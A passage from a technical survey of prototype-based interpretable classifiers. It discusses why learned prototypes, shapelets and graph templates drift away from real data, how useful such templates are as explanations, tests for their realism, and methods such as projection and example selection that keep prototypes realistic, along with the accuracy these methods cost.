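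The value of $\alpha$ at which accuracy falls means little by itself. In GLVQ, each example's classification cost lies between −1 and 1, while the representativity cost has no upper limit, so even a very small $\alpha$ had a large effect on Tecator. Hammer and colleagues therefore suggested that future work require correct classification and choose the most representative prototypes that achieve it. This would remove drift that doesn't improve accuracy, but wouldn't force the prototypes all the way to the class means.

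### Learned shapelets in time series

A shapelet is a short pattern that helps to tell classes of time series apart, such as a particular dip in a heartbeat recording. It is a prototype for part of a series. Grabocka, in *Time-series Classification*, defines the distance between series $i$ and shapelet $k$ as

$$M_{ik}=\min_j\ \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(T_{i,\,j+l-1}-S_{kl}\big)^2$$

where $T_i$ is the series, $S_k$ is the shapelet and $L$ is its length. The shapelet slides along the series, and the best match counts. A linear readout turns the list of distances into a prediction. This is close to the design of the template network, with the best position along the series in place of the best coupling between nodes.

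The first shapelet methods cut their patterns out of training series, so every shapelet was a piece of real data. Testing all the candidates took time proportional to $N^2T^4$ for $N$ series of length $T$. Grabocka, Schilling and colleagues (2014), in *Learning time-series shapelets*, instead learned the shapelets by gradient descent on the classification loss. Their method did significantly better overall than 13 others across 28 datasets.

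Learned shapelets often fail to match any real piece of a series, as Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization*. The 2014 method for learning shapelets starts from cluster averages of real segments, according to *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016), so the starting point is unlikely to be the cause. The method's readout is linear, so a non-linear readout cannot be the cause either. This weakens Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues' suggestion that the non-linear readout explains why their templates look unrealistic.

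Vandewiele, Ongenae and De Turck (2019), in *GENDIS*, find shapelets by an evolutionary search without gradients, and list it as an advantage that the shapelets need not occur in the data. They also describe shapelets as interpretable because people can plot them. But a user looking at the plot still has to work out what it means for a series to be near a pattern that no series contains.

*Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series* (Kidger, Morrill and Lyons, 2020) points out that the distance between a series and a shapelet can predict the class well even when the two are not similar, so training exerts "no pressure towards interpretability". The paper adds a penalty equal to each shapelet's distance from the closest training series, again at the best position. This penalty pulls the shapelet towards a single real case, rather than towards the middle of its class as Hammer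 and colleagues' term does.

Kidger and colleagues also feed the logarithm of each distance to their linear readout. This should reduce the benefit of distant shapelets, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the distances. In the earlier two-node example, taking logarithms shrinks the gap for a template edge of 10 from 8.5 to 0.24. With logarithms, a template edge of 1.1, which is almost identical to the first input, gives a gap of 4.4. With their penalty, Kidger and colleagues obtained shapelets that resembled the data and still showed useful differences between classes, such as the direction of the bottom loop, which distinguishes a handwritten 5 from a 6.

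### The price of realistic shapelets

Wang, Emonet and colleagues used adversarial training to make shapelets realistic. Their classifier is a small convolutional network whose filters serve as the shapelets. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish these filters from real pieces of training series. Each round of training improves the classifier, then improves the discriminator, and then changes the shapelets so that the discriminator classifies them as real pieces.

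On a dataset of wine measurements, a shapelet looked nothing like a real segment early in training but resembled one by the end, when the classification loss was also close to zero. For other datasets, Wang, Emonet and colleagues plotted the three shapelets that mattered most to the predictions, which was sensible because a shapelet can look realistic and contribute nothing. The regularised shapelets followed real series much more closely than those from the 2014 method or from the same network without a discriminator.

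They tested accuracy on 85 datasets, averaging over five random starts. The table gives the means and some individual results, in percent.

| Dataset | Classes | Learned shapelets (2014 method) | Network without discriminator | Network with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 37 | 52.2 | 76.7 | 39.9 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 3 | 59.2 | 83.4 | 66.0 |
| HandOutlines | 2 | 48.1 | 90.0 | 89.7 |
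| FiftyWords | 50 | 73.0 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| ECG200 | 2 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Lightning2 | 2 | 82.0 | 68.9 | 80.3 |
| Mean of all 85 | | 77 | 80 | 76 |

The discriminator lowers accuracy by 4 points, judging by the two networks that differ only in whether they have one. Wang, Emonet and colleagues instead emphasise the comparison with the 2014 method, which makes realism seem to reduce accuracy very little. They also credit the regularisation with large gains on three datasets, including HandOutlines, but the network without a discriminator was at least as accurate on all three, so the gains came from replacing the older model.

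Results on individual datasets also differed widely from the average. Accuracy on Adiac fell by almost half, while on FiftyWords, which has even more classes, it did not fall. On Lightning2 it rose by 11 points, although the test set has only 61 series. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes a general trade-off between performance and interpretability in learned shapelets, but these results suggest that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the dataset. Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from the difficulty of adversarial training, in which case a better method of keeping shapelets realistic would reduce accuracy less.

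### Image prototypes on either side of typical

Prototypes can be atypical without being exaggerated. ProtoPNet, the image classifier of Chen, Li and colleagues, has two extra loss terms. One pulls the image patches of a class towards its prototypes, and the other pushes them away from the prototypes of other classes. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the two terms together move prototypes as far from the decision boundary as possible while keeping them within their class, and calls such prototypes "trivial".

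Support vector machines rely on examples at the boundary between classes, so Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained "support" prototypes, which lie close to it, by adding a loss term that makes prototypes of different classes more similar. Their model, ST-ProtoPNet, has one branch with support prototypes and another with trivial ones, and adds the scores of both to make its final prediction. In the trivial branch, a different loss term makes the most similar prototypes of different classes less alike.

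Neither kind of prototype can grow without bound, because the model scales each one to length 1. Projection also makes every final prototype a real image patch, so the two kinds differ in which patches the model keeps. A support prototype for one bird species might be a patch that closely resembles another species. Such a patch is a real example of its class but a poor guide to what the class usually looks like, so guaranteeing that prototypes are realistic does not guarantee that they are representative.

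A prototype far from the boundary can also be a poor explanation. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that some trivial prototypes showed the background instead of the bird, while support prototypes mostly showed parts of the bird. When species look alike but live in different places, the background separates them more easily than the plumage does.

ST-ProtoPNet was more accurate than earlier prototype models on photographs of birds, cars and dogs. This is only indirect evidence for support prototypes, since combining two classifiers often improves accuracy whatever their prototypes look like. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) notes that the model needs equal numbers of support and trivial prototypes, and suggests that a flexible number might be better for classes of unequal size.

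Some recent image models define prototypes partly by how well they represent the data. *ProtoGMVAE* (2026) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a latent space and reconstructs them. Its prototypes are the components of a Gaussian mixture that approximates the distribution of the training images in that space, and they don't belong to particular classes. The paper reports that earlier models of this type represented the distribution poorly and needed extra constraints to keep their prototypes diverse.

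### When separation and resemblance conflict

An unrealistic prototype does not prove that a realistic one would be less accurate. With two equally common Gaussian clusters, typical prototypes are optimal, but unrestricted LVQ2.1 still moves its prototypes towards infinity. Testing whether realism reduces accuracy requires making the prototypes more realistic and measuring accuracy again, as Hammer and colleagues did on the Tecator dataset.

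The conflict is real when the classifier can place the boundary only by moving the prototypes, and typical positions put it in the wrong place. In the case with 80 percent of examples in one class, the rarer class's prototype had to move away because the boundary always ran halfway between the two prototypes. A readout that adds a constant to the difference between the squared distances removes this restriction, so the prototypes can stay at the cluster centres and the error falls from 24.0 percent to the optimal 15.8 percent.

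A classifier with more prototypes may not need unrealistic ones. In the example with four points, a classifier with one prototype per class had to place prototypes outside the convex hull to classify every point correctly. With two per class, it can use the four points themselves as prototypes and make no mistakes. The original class means would also work with a non-linear readout, because each point has a different pair of distances to them, but they would not work with a linear readout of the squared distances. Extra flexibility is not always enough in practice. Wang, Emonet and colleagues used 60 shapelets per class, and making the shapelets more realistic still reduced average accuracy.

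The template network has a non-linear readout and usually several templates per class, so it should need unrealistic prototypes less than LVQ does. Its templates on PTC may have drifted from real graphs without improving accuracy much. On 4-CYCLES, learned templates far outperformed sampled ones, so a few randomly chosen real graphs can be a poor substitute, but well-chosen ones might do better. Adding a representativity term to the template network's loss and measuring accuracy on PTC with different weights on that term would show how much of the drift improves accuracy.

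## What an unrealistic template can and cannot explain

The explanation "mutagenic, because it resembles template 1" means little if every molecule is far from template 1. Suppose two real molecules are typically about 1 apart in FGW distance, while a new molecule is 8 from template 1 and 9 from template 2. The new molecule is closer to template 1, but it is eight times as far from that template as it typically is from another real molecule. Molecules similar to the new one don't resemble template 1 either. The square root of the FGW distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so any molecule within 1 of the new one is at least 3.3 from template 1.

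Large distances can still be informative. In the earlier two-node example, a template with an edge of 10 was far from both inputs, but the gap between their distances to it was wider than it would have been with a copy of either input as the template. The prediction does depend on these distances, but saying that an input "resembles" a template is misleading because a chemist would then look for shared features that may not exist.

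Saying that a template stands for a class is also risky, because the readout can treat a large distance from the template as evidence for a label. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues coloured each template in their plots by its predicted class, but this prediction may be an extrapolation. If every molecule is at a distance of 7 to 10 from a template, the readout is never trained on a distance near 0, which is the template's distance to itself. The readout could then label the template "non-mutagenic" and the molecules closest to it "mutagenic".

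When a graph network processes the input molecules first, translating a template's latent vectors back into atoms might not produce a readable molecule. The templates don't pass through the network, and their node vectors are adjustable numbers. In a real molecule, a node's vector agrees with its bonds because message passing uses those bonds to compute it. But a template node can have the vector of a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens even if the template's edges connect it to nothing.

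### The distances and the coupling

The readout receives only the distances to the templates. With four templates, a user can change one of the four distances and see how the probabilities respond. The triangle inequality limits which changes are possible. If two templates are 1 apart and a molecule is 4 from one of them, setting its distance to the other to 20 would test the readout on an input that no graph can produce.

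The coupling adds detail about individual atoms. It shows which template nodes each atom matched, and it also divides the distance among the atoms. The share of input node $i$ is

$$c_i=\sum_{j,k,l}\Big(\alpha\,(C_{ij}-\bar C_{kl})^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|f_i-\bar f_k\|^2\Big)\,T_{ik}\,T_{jl}$$

and the shares add up to the FGW distance. In the earlier example, a carbon bonded to an oxygen was 0.59 from a template with a carbon, a nitrogen and an edge of 0.4. The carbon's share is 0.045 and the oxygen's is 0.545. Almost all of the distance comes from the oxygen, as a chemist would expect, because the template has a nitrogen in its place.

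Exaggerating a template's features can distort the nodes' shares of the distance without changing the coupling. Multiplying the features by 5 gives the template's carbon a carbon value of 5 and its nitrogen a nitrogen value of 5. The best coupling stays the same, but the distance rises to 10.59. The carbon still has the best available partner, yet its share of the distance grows from 8 to 38 percent. That increase comes entirely from the template's inflated values, so it is not evidence about the molecule.

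The coupling has other limits as an explanation:

- Every atom must distribute all of its weight, so an atom that resembles nothing in the template still gets a partner.
- Symmetric molecules have several equally good couplings. Swapping the two oxygens of nitrobenzene changes no cost, but the solver returns only one version.
- The solver may stop at a local optimum, so another starting point can give a different matching.
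- A close match with a template that the readout ignores does not explain the prediction.

A user can address the last problem by multiplying each atom's share by the readout's sensitivity to that template's distance and summing the results over all templates. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, developed a related method for prototype networks and for graph kernel networks, which compare inputs with learned graph filters. The method traces importance from the similarity scores back to the nodes using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs according to their average contributions. They note that earlier evaluations of such models mostly consisted of inspecting the learned filters or the prototypes projected onto the data.

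### Contrasts between templates

Comparing two templates can be more informative than looking at either one. Suppose an atom matches a node with a carbon value of 5 and an oxygen value of 3 in template 1, and a node with values of 5 and 1 in template 2. The squared feature differences are:

| Input atom | To template 1 | To template 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 25 | 17 | 8 |
| Oxygen | 29 | 25 | 4 |

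Replacing the carbon by an oxygen lowers the difference from 8 to 4, so it moves the molecule towards template 1 relative to template 2. The whole effect comes from the gap between the templates' oxygen values, 3 and 1. The carbon value of 5 looks the strangest, but both templates share it, so it doesn't affect the last column. If it were 50 in both templates, the differences would still be 8 and 4.

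The explanation then becomes "more oxygen at this position favours template 1 over template 2", which a chemist can understand without believing that either template is a molecule. To find such contrasts, a user must first align the two templates by computing the coupling between them. The method works best when an atom matches corresponding nodes in both templates and the readout relies on differences between distances. A non-linear readout may also use what the distances have in common, for example as a rough measure of a molecule's size, and the contrast would miss that.

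### Are exaggerated templates caricatures?

A caricature exaggerates the features that distinguish a face from an average one, and people recognise it because they know what ordinary faces look like. Exaggerated templates could be informative for the same reason. The margin-optimal prototypes of Crammer and colleagues can be exaggerated in this way. In the earlier example on a line, reducing the prototype's distance from the other class by a third recovers the real example.

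Archetypal analysis, a statistical method, also explains data as mixtures of a few extreme cases, called archetypes. These archetypes always lie within the convex hull of the data, so the method is a precedent for extreme templates but not for impossible ones.

The comparison with caricature also fails when a template has odd features unrelated to the classes. If a number in the template barely affects the loss, training can leave it at almost any value, and shrinking the template does not make it realistic. Someone looking at a single template cannot tell which odd features exaggerate a real difference and which are artefacts.

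Evidence on both sides comes from methods that search for the graph that a trained classifier scores highest for a given class. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) assigns a probability to each possible edge and atom type and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent. Its objective also rewards graphs whose embedding is similar to the class's average embedding.

For a classifier trained on MUTAG, the method's "mutagenic" graph had five nitro groups and its "non-mutagenic" graph had no oxygen. Every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so the "non-mutagenic" graph doesn't resemble any molecule in its class. Together, the graphs still suggest a sensible contrast, because Wang and Shen report that molecules with more nitro groups are more likely to be mutagenic.

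A second experiment is stronger evidence because it tested a conclusion drawn from an inaccurate graph. A classifier with 99.6 percent accuracy had learned to recognise several small patterns of coloured nodes, including one called House-X. The graph generated for House-X did not match the true pattern, but the classifier labelled it House-X with probability 1. Wang and Shen inferred that the classifier checked only how many neighbours of other colours certain nodes had. They found eight false patterns that satisfied this rule and attached each to the same 5,000 graphs. The classifier labelled between 55 and 88 percent of the graphs House-X, depending on the pattern. Testing patterns that break the rule would show whether the classifier also accepts other dense patterns.

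The same paper has the clearest case of an artefact. When Wang and Shen removed the similarity reward, the "mutagenic" graph got a much higher score but had no nitro group. They concluded that such a graph may reveal nothing meaningful about how the model classifies real data. The graph does show that the network can give a high score for the wrong reasons, but this may never happen with a real molecule.

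*XGNN* (2020), an earlier method of this kind, gives another reason for caution. The "non-mutagenic" graphs it generated for a MUTAG classifier often contained chlorine, which suggested that the classifier treated chlorine as evidence against mutagenicity. But when the search started from a chlorine atom, it also found graphs with chlorine that the classifier labelled "mutagenic".

A strange graph is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses. The House-X graph became informative once Wang and Shen turned it into a rule and tested that rule on other graphs. The same approach would work for templates. A researcher could identify a difference between two templates, change real molecules accordingly, and check whether the predictions change as expected.

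### Realism in generated graphs

Researchers who generate explanation graphs also disagree about how realistic these graphs need to be. *XGNN* builds a graph one edge at a time by reinforcement learning and penalises any atom with more bonds than its valency allows. The paper argues that an optimised image can still show recognisable patterns, whereas an abstract graph is hard to visualise and not meaningful. But it concedes that its graphs may not be real compounds, because valency is the only chemical rule it applies.

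In *MAGE*, Yu and Gao (2024) measured how often generated graphs are chemically valid. Their own method assembles graphs from fragments of real molecules, such as rings. The table gives the percentage of valid graphs for PTC, the dataset on which Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues inspected their templates, and for Mutagenicity, another set of compounds.

| Method | Valid graphs, PTC | Mean class probability, PTC | Valid graphs, Mutagenicity | Mean class probability, Mutagenicity |
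|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 45 | 98.0 | 30 | 94.1 |
| GNNInterpreter | 7 | 93.8 | 16 | 92.4 |
| MAGE | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 99.6 |

Class probability is a poor indicator of whether a graph is valid. A classifier can assign a probability near 1 to a graph that breaks the rules of chemistry, because it wasn't trained to reject such graphs.

Similar embeddings don't guarantee realism either. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two meaningless graphs for MUTAG's non-mutagenic class, one with far too many edges and one that is a simple chain. The classifier gave both a probability of nearly 100 percent, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average graph. The method therefore discards graphs whose ratio of edges to nodes is more than three standard deviations from the class mean, and rates the rest by the geometric mean of their scores for similarity, probability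 and this ratio.

Yue and colleagues' rating measures how typical a graph is of the dataset, not whether it could exist. In the non-mutagenic class, the ratio of edges to nodes has a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.044. Nitrobenzene, a real non-mutagenic compound, has nine edges and nine nodes. Its ratio of 1 passes the filter but limits its rating to at most 0.29, while the graph they present as valid gets 0.63.

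Making a graph realistic can also hide what the classifier has learned. Yue and colleagues distinguish between explaining a model and explaining a dataset, and a generator trained on real molecules may mostly explain the dataset. When Yu and Gao removed the training term that ties MAGE's generator to the classifier, the mean class probabilities on Mutagenicity were still 98 and 99 percent. This version still assembled fragments chosen for each class, but the result shows that a high probability is weak evidence that a realistic graph captures what is special about the classifier.

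Other methods rely even more directly on the data. *PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) clusters the embeddings of training graphs, chooses graphs near the centre of each cluster and searches them for a shared subgraph. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2025) generates realistic graphs with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data, and then selects the one with the highest class score. The classifier plays no part in generating the graphs, so it cannot make them less like the data. However, neither method is likely to reveal a pattern that the classifier responds to but that is absent from the data, such as the graph without a nitro group.

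How much realism helps also depends on the data. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), which also uses diffusion to generate explanations, notes that molecules obey strict constraints. According to the paper, modelling the data distribution would probably add overhead without any benefit on synthetic graphs with few constraints. An unrealistic template may therefore matter less for 4-CYCLES, where chemistry doesn't limit which graphs are possible, than for the molecules in PTC.

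*GCFX* (2026) searches for a small, diverse set of counterfactuals rather than a graph that maximizes a score. These counterfactuals are graphs that show how members of a class would have to change to get another label. Using them is similar to comparing two templates, but both templates may be far from the data, while a useful counterfactual has to stay close to the graphs it explains.

Templates have one advantage over all these graphs. They are part of the classifier, so a separate explanation method cannot have made them look strange. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, point out that when an explanation method produces an odd result for a molecule, the result alone cannot show whether the method failed or the model learned a shortcut. They therefore built 14 graph networks with hand-set weights, so that the correct explanation is known. With a template, the uncertainty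 is about which of its features affect the predictions.

### Four tests

Anyone with a trained model and its data can run four tests to find out how much the model's templates explain. The POT tutorial by Mazelet and Flamary is convenient for practice because it runs in about two and a half minutes. The tutorial's templates have latent features unless the user removes the graph network. It prints a test accuracy of 1.0, but this covers only the last ten of the 50 test graphs, so a proper baseline should average accuracy over all 50.

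The simplest test is the ratio discussed with the PTC plot, which compares a template's distance to its nearest training graph with the typical distance between nearest neighbours in the data. Both distances must use the same $\alpha$ and, if the model has a graph network, the node vectors that network produces. Computing distances for all of PTC's roughly 59,000 pairs of molecules should take a few minutes at the speed Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues report.

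A ratio near 1 would make "resembles" a fair description, at least for molecules close to the template. With a ratio of 8, as in the opening example, only comparisons between distances would be informative. Uneven node weights alone can raise the ratio, so it helps to repeat the calculation with equal weights. A user could find out how the templates differ from the data with the measures that Das and Heindorf use for generated graphs. These compare the distributions of node degrees, clustering coefficients (how often a node's neighbours are also linked to each other) and the eigenvalues that summarise a graph's structure. The results would be rough with only four templates.

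A chemical validity check applies to templates with adjacency matrices and no graph network. Give each node its most likely atom type, keep edges above 0.5, remove nodes with almost no weight and test whether the result obeys the rules of valency. Then put the rounded template back into the classifier and compare the predictions:

- If the rounded template is valid and the predictions barely change, a chemist can read it as a molecule.
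- If it is valid but the predictions change, the picture leaves out something that the classifier uses.
- If it is invalid, it is not a molecule, though its contrasts with other templates may still be useful.

The second outcome can occur, for example, when a carbon has edges of 0.4 to twelve other nodes. Its total bond strength is then 4.8, more than the four bonds that carbon can form. Rounding removes all twelve edges and leaves an isolated carbon, which passes the valency test but has lost all of the structure.

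The most direct test of whether the unrealistic parts matter is to swap each template for its nearest training graph and count how many predictions on held-out graphs change. If few change, the real graphs can replace the templates in an explanation. If many change, the readout needs to be retrained with the real graphs in place before concluding anything, because the old readout may have been trained on larger inputs than the real graphs produce.

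In the two-node example, a template edge of 10 puts the inputs of length 1 and 2 at distances of 40.5 and 32, and a readout might place its boundary at 36.25. Replacing the template with the nearest real edge, which has length 2, changes the distances to 0.5 and 0. Both are below the old boundary, so the two inputs get the same label and one of them is misclassified. Moving the boundary to 0.25 separates them again. If retraining the readout restores accuracy, the classifier did not need unrealistic templates, although the original model's predictions depended on them. If accuracy stays low, the nearest real graphs lack information that the learned templates carried.

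Finally, retraining with other random seeds shows which features of the templates are arbitrary. Proszewska and Siddharth's evaluation framework requires explanations to remain stable when the random initialisation changes. Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues report that templates and node embeddings differ between models and data splits, but do not measure by how much.

Templates from different runs come in no particular order, so the user should pair them by FGW distance if they are templates on raw graphs. Graph networks from separate runs have different latent spaces, so it is better to compare their templates' distances to the same held-out molecules. A feature that changes from run to run while accuracy stays the same probably comes from the initialisation, and an explanation should leave it out. A feature that recurs is a better candidate for an explanation, but the loss may push every run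 towards the same artefact, so the user still needs to change that feature in real molecules and check the predictions. If the templates vary but the contrasts between them recur, the contrasts are the part worth reporting.

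## Methods that keep prototypes close to the data, and their cost

A designer can build the classifier so that its prototypes stay realistic, instead of testing them after training. Researchers have tried choosing prototypes from the data, moving learned prototypes onto real examples, generating prototypes with a network trained to reproduce the data, and limiting how much of each input the classifier compares with the prototypes.

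Training the same model with and without such a constraint directly measures the constraint's effect on accuracy, but few papers do this. Most compare the constrained model with an ordinary network without prototypes, so the difference in accuracy also reflects every other design change.

### Selecting real examples

Bien and Tibshirani treat the choice of prototypes as a covering problem. Every training example is a candidate, and each candidate has a ball of fixed radius around it. A good prototype for the digit 7 has many 7s in its ball and few other digits. The method minimises

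$$\sum_i \xi_i+\sum_i \eta_i+\lambda P$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if no prototype of the right class covers example $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\eta_i$ counts the prototypes of other classes that cover it, and $P$ is the number of prototypes. The price per prototype, $\lambda$, is usually one divided by the number of training examples, so it only breaks ties.

An exact solution would take too long on a large dataset, so a greedy algorithm adds one prototype at a time. It scores each candidate by counting the examples of the candidate's class that its ball would newly cover, then subtracting the number of examples of other classes in the ball and $\lambda$. It adds the candidate with the highest score and stops when no score is positive. On the ZIP code digits, the first prototype was a 1 whose ball contained 986 images of 1s and four images of other digits, for a score of about 982.

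The best set misclassified 2.49 percent of the test images, compared with 3.09 percent when all 7,291 training images served as prototypes. The 2.49 percent is slightly optimistic because it is the lowest test error over many radii. Real examples can make an accurate classifier, but this set had 3,372 prototypes, far too many to look through. After the first 458, each prototype covered only itself. A higher $\lambda$ would leave those out, but the error kept falling as $\lambda$ decreased.

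The set is still informative about the data. It includes 493 of the 1,194 training images of 0 but only 7 of the 1,005 images of 1, because people write 1s much more uniformly.

Choosing prototypes from real examples works poorly when no example lies where the classifier needs one, which is common in high-dimensional spaces. Bien and Tibshirani found that adding cluster averages to the candidates helped most in such spaces. In their view, allowing prototypes to lie anywhere helps accuracy but makes them harder to interpret. For instance, if each example is an English word, a prototype that blends hundreds of words means little to a reader.

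A real example can also be atypical. Older "condensing" methods, for example, keep a subset of the training data but tend to keep examples at the boundary between classes, whereas Bien and Tibshirani's method favours regions where one class dominates.

The greedy algorithm needs only the distances between examples, which need not satisfy the triangle inequality, so it would work with unmodified FGW distances. Greedily chosen graphs would be a stronger baseline for learned templates than the random samples used on 4-CYCLES.

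### Using every training graph

A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids the choice by keeping all the data. In *k-Nearest Neighbors in Gromov–Wasserstein Space*, Hohmeier, Fraiman and Moosmüller (2026) compute a new graph's distance to every training graph and let the $k$ closest vote on the label, so every explanation refers to a real graph. They use the Gromov-Wasserstein distance for structure alone and a version of the FGW distance for graphs with node features.

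They prove that the classifier is universally consistent. As the training set grows, its error approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve, whatever the distribution of the data, provided that $k$ also grows but its ratio to the size of the training set approaches zero. With unlimited data, relying on real graphs would therefore not reduce accuracy. They do not show how many graphs are enough.

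The table gives their results in percent, next to the share of the largest class, which is the accuracy of always predicting that class.

| Dataset | Largest class | Neighbours, structure and features | Neighbours, structure only | Graph convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZR | 78.77 | 86.95 | 85.21 | 82.49 |
| COX-2 | 78.16 | 80.31 | 77.95 | 78.16 |
| PROTEINS | 59.57 | 74.75 | 70.44 | 59.57 |
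| IMDB-B | 50.00 | – | 65.10 | 57.80 |
| IMDB-M | 33.33 | – | 38.47 | 37.37 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier looks strong here partly because the graph network is weak. On COX-2 and PROTEINS, the network's accuracy equals the share of the largest class to two decimals, and on COX-2 it identified no active molecules. The template network scored 82.9 percent on PROTEINS in its own evaluation, or 78.8 percent on raw graphs, though under different test conditions. Hohmeier and colleagues also report results for the best values of $k$ and $\alpha$ on each dataset, which makes their method look somewhat better than it is.

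On COX-2 and PROTEINS, the best $\alpha$ was 0, so the distance ignored the edges. Two COX-2 molecules therefore count as similar if their atoms have similar spatial coordinates, whatever their bonds. A chemist who thought the explanation was about bonds would misunderstand it, even though the neighbour is a real molecule.

The distance can also be unsuited to the task. One synthetic dataset mixes random graphs with graphs that have two faint communities. Nearest neighbours classified 62.0 percent of the graphs correctly, while a method that compares the graphs' shortest paths reached 96.5 percent. When the communities were more pronounced, nearest neighbours classified every graph correctly.

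### Moving prototypes onto training patches

ProtoPNet, an image classifier by Chen, Li and colleagues, periodically projects its learned prototypes onto the training data, replacing each one with the latent vector of the most similar training patch.

Projection leaves a prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a short distance and the predicted class has a large enough lead over the others. Zhang and colleagues prove a precise condition of this kind for a related operation, where their graph model trims the input and so moves its embedding. The same algebra applies when the prototype moves instead, because the similarity score, which ProtoPNet also uses, depends only on the distance between embedding and prototype.

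Suppose that each class has $m$ prototypes and that its score is the sum of the input's similarities to them. Let $d$ be the distance between the input and a prototype before projection, and choose any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A correct prediction survives projection if:

- every prototype of the correct class is within $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ of the input and moves by at most $(\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\,d$;
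- every other prototype moves by at most $\theta d-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$;
- the correct class leads by at least $2m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$.

Under these conditions, the correct class loses at most half of the required lead and any other class gains at most half.

With five prototypes per class, as in ProtGNN, and $\delta=0.5$, prototypes of the correct class must be within 0.71 of the input and may move by 22 percent of their distance from it. The required lead is 8.1, but five prototypes at a distance of 0.71 would give the class a total score of only 5.5, so they have to be closer. Even if the prototypes hardly move, the required lead stays above 6.9. The guarantee therefore covers only inputs that are close to all the prototypes of their class, and an input is unlikely to be close to all of them if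 they represent different kinds of example. For other inputs, the effect of projection has to be measured.

The closest available measurement comes from Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022). They retrained ProtoPNet with the same small encoder they used for an ordinary network and for their own model, ProtoVAE, which does not use projection. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
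|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2 | 94.7 | 99.4 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.5 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 83.9 | 67.8 | 84.6 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.7 | 58.7 | 87.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3 | 88.6 | 92.2 |

ProtoPNet lost between 3.7 and 28 points. Gautam and colleagues attribute the loss to projection, arguing that the training data contain too few good representatives of each class. Duplicate prototypes may be another cause. On QuickDraw, the ten prototypes for "lion" corresponded to only two training images, so most of them were duplicates. Such duplication would limit accuracy even without projection. Gautam and colleagues did not train ProtoPNet without projection, so the table does not separate the two effects.

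### Searching for the nearest piece of a molecule

An image has a manageable number of patches, but a molecule has far too many connected pieces to check them all. ProtGNN therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from game-playing programs. To project a prototype, it searches the training graphs of the prototype's class:

1. The whole graph is the root of the search tree.
2. Each step removes one node, chosen from those at the edge of the graph with the fewest neighbours so that the rest stays connected. A path ends when five or fewer nodes remain.
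3. The graph network embeds each remaining piece, and the model computes its similarity to the prototype.
4. After 20 passes, the search returns the piece with the highest similarity, and the prototype takes on that piece's embedding.

In each pass, the search chooses the removal $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+5R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}$$

where $R(a)$ is the similarity right after the removal, $Q(a)$ is the average similarity at the ends of the paths that began with it, and $C(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose that two removals have equal $Q$ and $R=1$, and that the search has tried one of them eight times and the other once. The second term is 1.7 for the first removal and 7.5 for the second, so the search tries the neglected one next. With only 20 passes it can still miss the nearest piece.

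Projection starts after 100 passes through the training data and repeats every 50 passes. Between projections, training keeps changing both the prototypes and the graph network. Zhang and colleagues stop training early based on validation accuracy. If training stops between two projections, the stored vector no longer matches the displayed piece exactly.

The ProtGNN paper compares the model with three ordinary graph networks on five datasets, using each network in turn as ProtGNN's encoder. ProtGNN was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Its accuracy ranged from 4.8 points lower to 9.0 points higher, with both extremes on a dataset of tweets represented as graphs. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and a MUTAG test set has about 19 molecules, so one molecule changes a run's accuracy by about 5 points. These results make a large loss of accuracy unlikely but cannot rule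 out a small one.

Projection slows training. On BBBP, ProtGNN took 506 seconds to train, compared with 178 seconds for the ordinary network, mostly because of the tree search used in projection.

Zhang and colleagues do not report ProtGNN's accuracy without projection. Its prototypes are real pieces of molecules by construction, but the evidence that they are good representatives is visual: drawings of prototypes with nitro groups and carbon rings, and a t-SNE plot in which they lie at the centres of groups of molecules.

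### Generating prototype graphs

Dai and Wang (2022), in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, argue that pieces of training graphs may not represent a class well. Their model, PxGNN, generates its prototypes instead:

1. An encoder learns to predict the labels, while a decoder learns to rebuild each training graph from the encoder's node vectors.
2. For each class, the method groups the graphs' embeddings into clusters and picks the real graph nearest to the centre of each. That graph's node vectors become the starting values of one prototype.
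3. The decoder turns the prototype's node vectors into node features and edge strengths, which form the prototype graph.
4. The encoder embeds this graph, and the classifier compares it with the input. The nearest prototypes vote on the label, with more weight for closer ones.

Training then adjusts the node vectors, encoder and decoder together to minimise

$$\mathcal L_c+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_R$$

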